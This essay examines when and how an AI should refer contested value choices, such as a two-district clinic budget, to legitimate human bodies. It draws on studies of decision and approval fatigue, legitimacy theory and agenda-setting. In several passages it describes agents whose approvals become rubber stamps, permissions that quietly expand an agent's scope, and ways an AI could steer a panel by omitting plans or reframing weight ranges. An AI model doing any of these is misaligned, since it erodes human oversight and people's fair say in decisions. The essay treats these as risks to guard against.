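Having the AI refer a choice only when its confidence falls below a threshold also fails. The AI may be almost certain of every figure in the clinic table, and equally certain that the range of weights leaves three plans open. Its confidence would then stay above the threshold, so it would never ask people to choose.

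Newer methods handle some practical problems that a referral would face. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* deals with experts who change over time, as a council does after an election. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) chooses an expert and decides whether extra advice for that expert is worth getting. Both methods still need someone to define what counts as a good result. The methods would suit the factual part of the clinic's weight, such as deciding which estimates of northern illness to send to an epidemiologist.

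### Whether people decide worse as the day goes on

A referral that passes these tests might still fail if the people who receive it are tired from making other decisions. The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, leaving the prisoner's situation as it is.

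This interpretation assumes that the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. But they didn't say whether it was as large, as Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*.

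Glöckner then used a simulation to show that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch tends to leave the favorable ones for the next session. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavorable cases would still fit but only 12% of the favorable ones. The simulated rate of favorable rulings fell from about 45% to almost zero.

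This explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for the starting rate of 65% and depends on the judge having some idea of how long the next case will take. Without that foresight, the simulated drop was only about 15 percentage points, and it arose because the original study left out the last 5% of cases. Fatigue may still have had some effect, but probably a far smaller one than you would infer from the headline figures.

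Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a better-controlled test. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line and 174 nurses. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a shift (6.5 hours in, on average) and nurses who had just started (0.6 hours in) took calls from the same queue. If fatigue mattered, the tired nurses should have relied more on their usual rating for each type of complaint and rated calls as more urgent.

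They did neither to any meaningful degree. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks, and in all four main tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. In the raw data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8:00 and 19.3% at around 18:00. This increase looks like fatigue, but different kinds of patients may call in the evening.

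The wider literature offers more support for decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, one of which examined 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. Andersson and colleagues object that most studies look for patterns after the fact, which gives researchers many ways to find one. Their own study infers fatigue from hours worked and covers only trained nurses in one organization, who have software to guide them. It can't show that residents would cope equally well with a day of budget disputes. Still, concern about decision fatigue is a weak reason for an AI to make a choice itself instead of referring it to people.

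Unlike decision fatigue, choice overload can affect a panel on its first decision of the morning, because it comes from facing too many options at once. Three clinic plans shouldn't cause much trouble, but an analysis with many regions could leave hundreds of undominated options. The panel would then need a shorter list rather than longer breaks, and whoever shortens the list gains agenda power.

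### When approval becomes routine

People may also stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. This can happen even to people who aren't tired, because someone who has approved fifty harmless requests has learned that reading them is rarely useful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. It also describes a separate experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

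Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would have. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% is too low to count the approvals as supervision.

Reviews of AI-written code show a milder trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' code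 may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no direct measure of its quality.

An automated check can replace a person who approves commands, because the right response to a dangerous command is to block it, but it can't replace residents choosing between North and South. A badly designed referral could still produce the same habit, particularly if it asks the council to approve a single plan after forty messages about routine purchases.

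The wording of the request may affect how carefully people consider it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because people engage more when asked about a course of action, though a plan also contains more to object to. The clinic AI should ask the council to choose one of three named plans, so that nobody can respond without picking one.

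Approvals, like past votes, are a poor guide to how much weight the council gives the north. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software workers may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, without trusting the agent any more than before.

### Asking less often

Batching similar cases reduces interruptions but makes some cases wait. Suppose one equipment request that the weights can't settle arrives each day. If the AI collects seven and asks once, it avoids six interruptions, but the requests wait a total of 21 days (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0). Batching is better if one interruption does more harm than delaying one request by three and a half days. It also lets the council see patterns that nobody would notice when looking at one request at a time, such as six of the seven going to the north.

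Urgent cases shouldn't wait for the batch. Wang and colleagues prove that the best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue, so an AI can't find it by scoring each question separately. Their method, which compares tasks in pairs, was tested in 864 simulated cases. It cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible policy, and 18% to 31% less than three common rules for when to ask.

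Asking about a policy could save more, because one answer might cover a year of cases. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

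The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they did not reliably reduce the total time once setup was included. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. Participants using the rules also blocked fewer of the unwanted actions than people who approved each action separately, by about 20 percentage points. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

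This experiment shows that a policy saves effort only if people commit to an answer. A council asked "How much extra should a sicker district's health gains count?" may well reply that it depends on the case. Asking about a policy will work better where the cases are alike, such as the daily posting of a spare nurse. The experiment doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless, because its three groups differed in several ways.

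Broad permissions save the most effort but carry the most risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares agents that ask for approval of a whole plan with agents that get permission for an entire session, and warns that "always allow" settings quietly extend what the agent may do. If the clinic council tells the AI to handle all unranked choices this year, that permission could end up covering the main budget as well as the nurse.

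A stakes threshold can limit referrals to choices where enough is at risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the level of approval to the level of risk and clearly showing whether each action is reversible. For the clinic, the threshold should depend on how much either district could lose, because two plans can have equal scores even though the south loses 4 units under one of them. The threshold should also apply to running totals, as the nurse's standing order does. Otherwise an official could carry out the move from Even to North as eight transfers, in each of which the south loses half a unit, which is below a threshold of 1.

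The final remedy is a deadline with a stated default, the plan that takes effect if nobody decides in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises that an agent should pause if its user doesn't respond, which is good advice for an email the agent hasn't sent yet. For the clinic, though, pausing keeps Old in force, and Old is worse than Even for both districts, so the safer default is to move to Even.

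A default can decide the outcome just as a tie-breaker does, so a body that answers to both districts should adopt it before the referral starts. The default also affects how hard people try to reach a decision. With Even as the default, a district that expects to lose has a reason to stall, because it gets 6 units a year until the decision and would get only 2 under its rival's plan. The authority could therefore put Even into force at the start of the budget year, set a three-month deadline for a decision, and require a vote at the deadline even if some members want to keep talking.

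## Choosing who should decide

The clinic authority has an interim plan and a deadline, but it hasn't decided whom to ask. It could refer the choice among North, Even and South to the residents, an elected or appointed body, the manager who runs the AI, or a citizens' panel, a group that organizers draw by lot from the public to hear evidence, discuss it and recommend or decide.

| Recipient | Source of authority | Typical failure | Suitable cases |
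|---|---|---|---|
| The people affected | They live with the result | The larger group outvotes the smaller, and some people can't take part | Small groups whose members have similar stakes |
| An elected or appointed body | An election or a legal mandate | Voters can't follow its decisions, or it gives no good reasons for them | Public budgets that recur every year |
| A citizens' panel | An equal chance of selection, and independence from officials | Few people accept the invitation, or officials ignore the result | Disputed values, when the usual body has a stake |
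| The AI's user or operator | The matter is their own, or falls within their job | They trade away other people's interests | Private choices and routine tasks |

The authority should first check whether the law already names the decision-maker. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes a "law-first" approach to AI alignment in general. The approach is attractive for a referral because a statute can assign the budget to a particular body even if it doesn't specify a weight for northern health. If the law doesn't settle who decides, the authority needs some account of what gives a decision-maker the right to choose.

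### What legitimacy adds to a good outcome

Legitimacy is the standing to settle a matter for people who may disagree with the result. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise doesn't confer it, because a person can know best what to do and still have no right to be obeyed. Gabriel applies a similar thought to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). People's moral beliefs vary widely, so Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles they can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the "true" ones.

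Consent is the most familiar source of legitimacy. It works well when a patient chooses a treatment, but badly when a health authority sets a budget. If every resident had to agree, one objector could keep the Old plan in force. Few people chose which health authority to live under, so living there is weak evidence that they consent to its decisions.

Thomas Christiano, another theorist of democracy, argues that when people disagree about justice, giving them an equal say treats them publicly as equals, and that anyone who overrides the result puts their own judgment above everyone else's. Estlund replies that fairness alone can't explain why we hold votes, since a coin toss is fair too. He thinks a democratic procedure must also tend to produce better decisions than a random one. That is harder to show for the clinic, where the evidence favors none of the three plans, but residents may still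 raise considerations that the table leaves out.

People who lose out from a decision also deserve reasons for it. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling criticize two popular aims for AI: following human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when an AI's work affects several parties, and that neither has the right kind of justification. They want AI to follow principles that result from a fair process and can be justified to the people the AI affects. For example, a southern patient who asks why the north got the money won't be satisfied to hear only that the manager intended it.

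Finally, somebody has to be accountable for the choice. Seth Lazar, who writes about the power people exercise through algorithms, asks separately what power is used for, how it is used and who is entitled to use it. An AI that picks a defensible plan by a consistent method can do well on the first two questions and still not be entitled to decide, since residents can't vote it out or make it reconsider.

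An old objection to this is that no procedure can justify a seriously unjust result. A majority that votes to take away a minority's medical care wrongs that minority, even if the votes are counted fairly. The natural reply is that voters can't do this here, because the AI has already removed the dominated options and the indefensible weights have been ruled out by argument.

The reply works only if the earlier steps would catch an injustice, and they might not. Suppose a plan to close the southern clinic would bring gains of 14 for the north and 0 for the south. It scores 14*w*, which is more than North's 2 + 8*w* at every admissible weight, and it ranks first whenever *w* is above 3/7. The plan would therefore make the shortlist, and North would be removed. If southern patients have a right to a basic level of care, the authority has to enforce that right separately, before the referral.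 The objection is much weaker once the authority does this, though residents can still challenge the level it set.

### Asking the people affected

A vote among residents could depend on the population of each district rather than the evidence about *w*, though residents seem the obvious people to ask because it is their health. Suppose the north has 60,000 residents and the south 40,000, and everyone votes for the plan that gives their own district the most. The north's plan wins with 60% of the vote. If the populations were reversed, the south's plan would win on the same evidence.

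A simple vote also doesn't measure how much each person stands to lose. Moving from Even to North gives the north 4 units and takes 4 from the south. On each district's own scale, the average southerner loses one and a half times as much as the average northerner gains, because fewer people share the loss. Residents might look beyond their own district, though. If every southerner prefers Even to North, Even wins a vote between the two if more than one in six northerners also prefer it.

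Giving each district one vote protects the south but may produce a tie between North and South, which leaves the current plan in force. If the current plan is Even, each district will block the other's favorite and Even will stay. If the current plan is Old, Even is the only alternative that both districts prefer, though each may hold out for something better. Requiring both districts to agree therefore strongly favors Even, and people who adopt this rule should know that.

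The case for asking residents rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin found that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who decides. For example, the North plan might draw nurses away from a neighboring county, but patients there would be affected only if that plan won. Goodin concludes that including everyone who could be affected by any possible option would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

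Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest giving people power in proportion to their stakes. That would deal with neighbors who have only a little to lose, but the clinic authority can't compare the two districts' stakes without a welfare weight. If it chooses North over South, the north gains 8 units and the south loses 7. The north has more at stake only if 8*w* exceeds 7(1 − *w*), which means *w* is above 7/15, or about 0.47. North also overtakes South at that weight, so anyone who allocated votes this way would already have decided between the two options.

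Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation, wants community decisions about AI to be "informed by everyone who they affect". This weaker version of the principle is easier to satisfy because an authority can learn about many more people than it can give votes to. But *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) holds that principles for AI are legitimate only if people's right to speak about and influence them is recognized first, and a survey whose results nobody has to use gives people little influence.

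Some of those affected can't take part, for different reasons.

A clinic building may last 30 years, and some of its patients aren't born yet. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for such people. A commissioner can object to a plan that leaves future patients to pay for repairs, but people who aren't born yet can't say so if the commissioner misunderstands their interests.

**Children.** Older children can speak for themselves, as 35 children aged 7 to 17 did in Ireland's 2022 children's assembly on biodiversity loss. Babies depend on their parents to speak for them. Parents usually want good care for their babies, but may also want lower taxes or a job at the northern clinic.

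An AI's comparison of farm subsidies would affect hens and cows. An advocate may know a great deal about what these animals need, but the animals can't appoint the advocate, follow the reasons or complain about the result. Their welfare has to count earlier, in the estimated gains and the range of weights, so that a plan can be ruled out for harming them before people choose.

**People abroad.** Suppose the North plan relies on recruiting nurses from a country that is short of them. Patients there could understand the issue and argue their case, but they have no claim on a council they don't elect. The authority can consult their health ministry or limit recruitment in advance, but letting the residents of two districts vote won't protect these patients.

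### Elected and appointed bodies

A council has real authority because residents chose it and can replace it, but elections are a weaker check on a single budget than they appear. The legal scholar Glen Staszewski draws on political science to argue that periodic elections don't hold officials accountable for specific policy decisions, and probably never will. A resident has to judge a councillor's record on clinics, roads and schools with a single vote.

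Accountability can make decisions worse. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson) shows that rational voters with imperfect information sometimes reward an official's bad actions and punish good ones. A councillor might back a new building in the north because voters will see it, even though visiting nurses would treat more people.

An appointed health board faces less of this pressure, but it needs some other claim to authority. A common view in American law is that agencies are legitimate because the elected president controls them. Bressman objects in *Beyond Accountability* that an agency can follow an elected leader faithfully and still treat people arbitrarily. So in the clinic case, a mayor's approval wouldn't excuse a board that favored the sicker district one year and the healthier one the next without explaining why.

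The public may trust independent experts more than elected bodies. Anthropic (2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans in which 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 19% for state and local government and 15% for AI companies. Yet 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. These answers concern AI policy and may not apply to health budgets, but they suggest that people can want an institution to act even if they don't trust it much.

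### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin worked out the best-known standard for such bodies in the late 1990s, when they were asking why patients should accept the limits American health insurers place on their care. Their premise is that fair-minded people may agree on general principles of justice and still disagree about rationing, because the principles aren't specific enough to settle it. The principles don't determine, for example, when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few, or how much priority the sickest patients deserve, which is the moral question behind the clinic's weights.

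Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions:

- **Publicity.** The body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting health needs within a limited budget.
- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
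- **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

A council could meet all four and choose any of the three clinic plans. Whether that is a weakness depends on what a fair procedure is supposed to do. If a budget's fairness doesn't depend on the procedure, which only helps to find a fair one, a council could follow every step and still choose an unfair budget. If the procedure itself makes the result fair, any budget it produces is fair. The most plausible reading lies between these, with some limits that hold whatever the council does and a procedure that makes its choice within them fair. This reading suits the clinic case, provided that the limits include the southern patients' right to basic care.

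Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their price, works in a broadly similar way. Its committees include lay members as well as clinicians and economists. They publish draft guidance with their reasons and invite comments, and an appeal panel can send the final version back. The health service normally has to pay for the new drugs they recommend.

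In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by giving the drug company Eisai just a read-only copy of the economic model behind its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. Eisai could read the figures but couldn't change them to test the effect on the results. The clinic authority should therefore publish its table as a working spreadsheet.

NICE has also asked the public about values. Beginning in 2002, it put general questions to a Citizens Council of 30 people and left decisions about individual drugs to its committees. In 2006 most members supported some form of "rule of rescue", which gives extra priority to saving identifiable people from imminent death. NICE declined to adopt one because other patients would have lost care as a result. In 2008 most members wanted the severity of an illness to count, preferably through the committees' judgment rather than a formula. In 2022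 NICE introduced a formula that multiplies the health gains from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7.

These multipliers are welfare weights, and they can change which plan is best. Suppose the survey puts the factual part of the clinic's ratio at 0.7. With no extra credit for severity, the ratio stays at 0.7 and South is best. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.84, which favors Even, and multiplying by 1.7 gives 1.19, which favors North. The authority can't simply borrow NICE's multipliers, because they apply to patients' conditions and not to whole districts. But NICE shows that an appointed body can adopt such numbers openly, and anyone can compare them with what the Citizens Council advised.

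### Whether to look for more reasons or count votes

A body that meets these conditions still has to choose one of the three plans. Herlitz and Sadek call for public deliberation, which is meant to produce new reasons for ranking the remaining options. The attitudes of the people affected can then influence the choice among those options, but can't be used to bring back one that the main criteria ruled out.

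In the clinic example, a new reason might come from the districts' shared history. Perhaps the south accepted a waste plant two years ago after councillors promised that the district would come first in the next health budget. No estimate of *w* would include that promise, but both districts might agree that it counts.

Deliberation may also produce nothing that both sides accept. *Aggregating out of indeterminacy* (Kogelmann, 2017) addresses the same problem in public reason liberalism, the view that political decisions need a justification that people with different values can accept. Many options can pass that test. Kogelmann argues, against the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that social choice theory can select one of them by aggregating people's rankings. Residents can combine the two proposals by looking for shared reasons until the deadline and then voting on whatever is still open.

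However, a vote makes it harder for the council to explain its decision. Moen points out in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that a group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three councillors agree to adopt North if the north is sicker and sickness deserves priority, and to adopt Even otherwise. One accepts both claims and votes for North. The second councillor accepts only the first claim and the third accepts only the second claim, so both vote for Even. Even wins two to one, but the council would struggle to write down its reasons, because a majority accepts each of the claims that together support North. Moen defends a deliberative procedure partly because it encourages members to share what they know.

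### Citizens' panels

A panel drawn by lot can help when the usual body has a stake in the answer. Its members don't need votes or donations, and every resident can have a chance to serve. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore recommends such a panel for a much larger question. Her proposed citizens' assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI labs and national governments.

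Organizers usually send invitations at random, then draw the members from those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education. The organizers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and the organizers selected 110. The quotas included people's level of concern about climate change, since the members might otherwise have been unusually worried about it. Quotas can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as patience for several weekends of discussion.

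The clinic authority would also have to decide how many seats each district gets. On a panel of 24, allocating seats by population would give the north 14 and the south 10, while equal representation would give each 12. Members should weigh arguments and not just vote for their district, but southern residents will find it easier to accept a result from a panel where northerners weren't the majority.

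Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000. A local panel would be far cheaper, but it might still cost more than learning *w* is worth. Suppose the panel takes 12 weeks, Even is in force during that time, and every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely. The delay alone would use up about seven-eighths of the value of learning *w*. If health gains fall in proportion to the money spent, the remainder would justify spending about £27,000 out of a £10 million budget. Paying 24 members £100 a day for four days would take £9,600 of that, and the authority would also need to pay for a room and a facilitator.

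So the case for a panel depends mainly on legitimacy, or on reusing its answer. If the panel decides how much priority a sicker district deserves, the authority can apply that answer for several years and spread the cost. But the panel can't make officials listen. Residents can't vote it out, so if it has the final say, somebody else must hear appeals.

### The AI's user or operator

The manager who asked the AI for a recommendation is the easiest person to consult, and software sends questions to its users by default. Asking the user is often right. Someone who asks an AI which of two jobs to take should make the final choice, because it is their life. The operator (the organization that deploys the AI) can also settle routine matters within its mandate, such as where to send a spare nurse.

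Letting the user choose becomes a problem when the choice mostly affects other people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the latest version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This chain of command helps resolve conflicting instructions, but ranking above the AI in it doesn't give a clinic manager the right to decide between two districts.

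The AI should therefore ask the manager where to send the referral, not which plan to adopt. If the manager replies "just pick North", the AI can draft the North budget, as long as it labels the draft as the manager's choice and tells the authority that Even and South are still open too.

### How AI developers have used public input

Developers are in the manager's position on a much larger scale. They decide how their models handle competing values, and the results affect many people who had no part in the decision. Several developers have asked the public for its views.

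| Exercise | Who took part | What changed | Who kept the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | An experimental model | Anthropic |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Parts of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Public Record, late 2025 | 51,993 Americans | No change tied to the answers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | People from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | An experimental tool for Claude | Anthropic |

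*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 exercise, which went furthest in turning answers into rules. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did.

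The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller would have scored 0.27 and failed, even though more than two-thirds of all participants agreed with it. The process is therefore stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule. People in the minority within both groups can still lose.

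About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Anthropic relied on its own constitution for the Claude model that customers used.

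Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they made many of the choices along the way. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275. They also set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. The most important omission for welfare weights is that they didn't ask participants how to trade one principle against another. They left that to the model, and say these trade-offs will need much more human input. People can easily agree that a clinic should be both efficient and fair, but the clinic still has to decide how much efficiency to give up for fairness.

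For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead asked people about concrete cases. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the model's earlier training included data related to human preferences. Disagreement was concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

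OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the hierarchy. They had some good reasons for caution, since participants judged single responses and hadn't considered risks such as mass political persuasion. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

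More recent efforts have reached more people, or different ones, without giving them more power. The Public Record survey measures opinion but does not commit Anthropic to anything specific. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says that the company's talks with clergy, philosophers and other scholars "might inform" Claude's constitution. People who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the goal was to refine the constitution. One conversation led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. With the reminder available, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

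*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the constitution leaves the decision to Anthropic, which ranks above operators and users. It adds that such a thorough document can appear to settle questions that should stay open for public debate. A developer can fairly reply that it has to train its models on something, and that a published document is easier to criticize than a secret one. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, says that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The 2023 and 2025 exercises were reasonably transparent, since the organizers released their data, and they made some progress on representation. They did little for accountability, because participants could not make the company reconsider.

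### Who should get the clinic referral

The council is the best body to decide about the clinic if the law makes it responsible for the budget and both districts elect its members. It can raise the money, defend the choice and correct it next year. Its northern majority is the main problem, and a panel with equal numbers from each district could offset this. The panel would recommend a plan, and the council would have to adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing. Southern residents could then appeal to a body that the northern majority doesn't control.

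This arrangement takes longer than asking the council alone, and the council could still ignore the panel. Giving the panel the final say would prevent that, but then people whom no one can remove would control the budget. The panel should have the final say only if the council has voted to give it that power, and only for plans that meet the floor on care.

A manager who has seen the table could influence which plan is chosen by picking who receives the referral. The council should therefore name the recipient before the AI scores the plans, and the AI should send the referral to that recipient even if the manager suggests someone else.

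## Presenting the options without steering the outcome

Suppose the council asks a panel with equal numbers from each district to recommend a plan. The AI no longer chooses, but it still produces most of what the members read: the plans, the range of weights, the tables, the summary of residents' comments and the answers to questions. Any of these can favor one plan, even if no one intends it. Agenda power is the influence that comes from deciding which options people consider and in what order.

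### Which plans reach the panel

The panel can only choose a plan that someone has thought of. Suppose the AI never considered a mobile clinic that would give the north 5 units and the south 8. The clinic would score 8 − 3*w*, more than the South plan at every admissible weight. It would be the best plan up to *w* = 6/11 (about 0.55), and North would be best above that. Even would no longer be best at any weight. Leaving out this plan affects the outcome more than any wording could, and nobody reading the table could tell that it was missing.

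*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the power of whoever makes the proposals. An official, called the setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed amount, called the reversion. The worse the reversion is for voters, the more the setter can get. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion is $4 million, this voter will accept anything up to $16 million, because both amounts are $6 million away from the preferred budget. If the reversion is $9 million, the setter can get no more than $11 million.

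The clinic works the same way if the manager puts one plan to a yes-or-no vote and both districts have to agree.

| If the vote fails | Plans that both districts would accept |
|---|---|
| Neither district gets anything | All five |
| Old stays in force | Even |
| Even stays in force | None |

In the first case, a manager who favors the north can get the North plan through, because 2 units are better for the south than none. A manager who favors the south can get the South plan through for the same reason. Putting the Even plan into force beforehand removes this power but also makes Even hard to replace.

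*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) studies an agenda setter who can hold several elections in a row. An operator who resubmits the North plan to the panel every month until it passes would be using the same advantage.

The order of votes can also decide the result. Suppose eight members of a 24-person panel prefer North, then Even, then South, and eight prefer Even, then South, then North. The other eight think that splitting the money would leave two half-staffed clinics, so they prefer South, then North, then Even. North beats Even, Even beats South, and South beats North, each by 16 votes to 8. If the panel votes on two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third plan always wins. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that in some circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though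 it leaves open how wide the range of those circumstances is.

### Moving one end of the range

A small change to the bottom of the range removes plans without anyone mentioning them.

| Bottom of the range for *w* | Plans that are best at some weight |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | North, Even and South |
| 0.45 | North and Even |
| 0.5 | North (tied with Even at exactly 0.5) |

At 0.45, South scores 5.85 and Even scores 6, and South falls further behind as *w* rises, so Even dominates the south's favorite plan. At 0.5, the panel has no choice left to make.

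A routine statistical choice could cause the first of these changes. The low end of 0.4 came from a survey estimate that a northern unit is between 2/3 and 4/3 of a southern one. Suppose that was a 95% interval around an estimate of 1. If an analyst reports an 80% interval instead, its low end rises from 0.67 to about 0.78, and the bottom of the range for *w* rises to 0.44. That is above 3/7, so the South plan is no longer an option, though it would have remained one with a 90% interval.

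The second change depends on the moral premise that the sicker district's health gains deserve at least one and a half times the weight. If the AI drops the opposing views because few people hold them, it has settled the dispute by popularity, and residents will see only a range that starts at 0.5.

Neither choice is necessarily wrong. A 95% interval is a convention too, and some moral views deserve to be excluded. But a panel that sees only the final range can't tell which of these choices the AI made, or that the South plan depended on one of them.

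### Why a bare percentage misleads

The AI might keep the whole range and report that North is best under 67% of the weightings. Decision analysts have a standard method for producing such figures, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). It starts from a weighted sum like the clinic's. As *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) explains, the analyst then places a probability distribution over the possible weights. For each option and each rank, the method finds the set of weights that give the option that rank. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) defines an option's rank at weights *w* as

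rank = 1 + the number of other options that score higher at *w*.

An option's rank acceptability index for a given rank is the share of the distribution that puts it in that rank. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies the method to country rankings, describes two other outputs. The central weight vector gives the weights a typical supporter of an option would hold, and the pairwise winning index is the probability that one option beats another.

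If every *w* from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, North ranks first 67% of the time, and its central weight is 0.6. It beats South 78% of the time. Mixed never ranks first, so a list of winners would leave it out, but it ranks second 43% of the time, more often than any other plan.

When nothing is known about the weights, SMAA's users often treat all values as "equally likely" by drawing them from a uniform distribution. But the clinic's weights can be written on several scales, and a distribution that is uniform on one isn't uniform on another.

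| What is spread evenly over its range | South best | Even best | North best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north's weight, *w* | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| The ratio of northern to southern weight, *w*/(1 − *w*) | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| The ratio of southern to northern weight, (1 − *w*)/*w* | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| The survey estimate and the moral multiplier, separately | 1% | 13% | 86% |

All four rows use the same admissible weights and the same plans. An analyst who wanted to help North could choose the last row and defend it as the most natural, since the range was built from those two parts. One who opposed North could choose the third row and call North's lead narrow.

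The share also changes when the ends of the range do, even if every plan stays on the list. Lowering the top from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces North's share in the first row from 67% to 50%. The share measures the length of an interval, but panel members may misread "67%" to mean that North is probably the right plan or that two-thirds of people support it.

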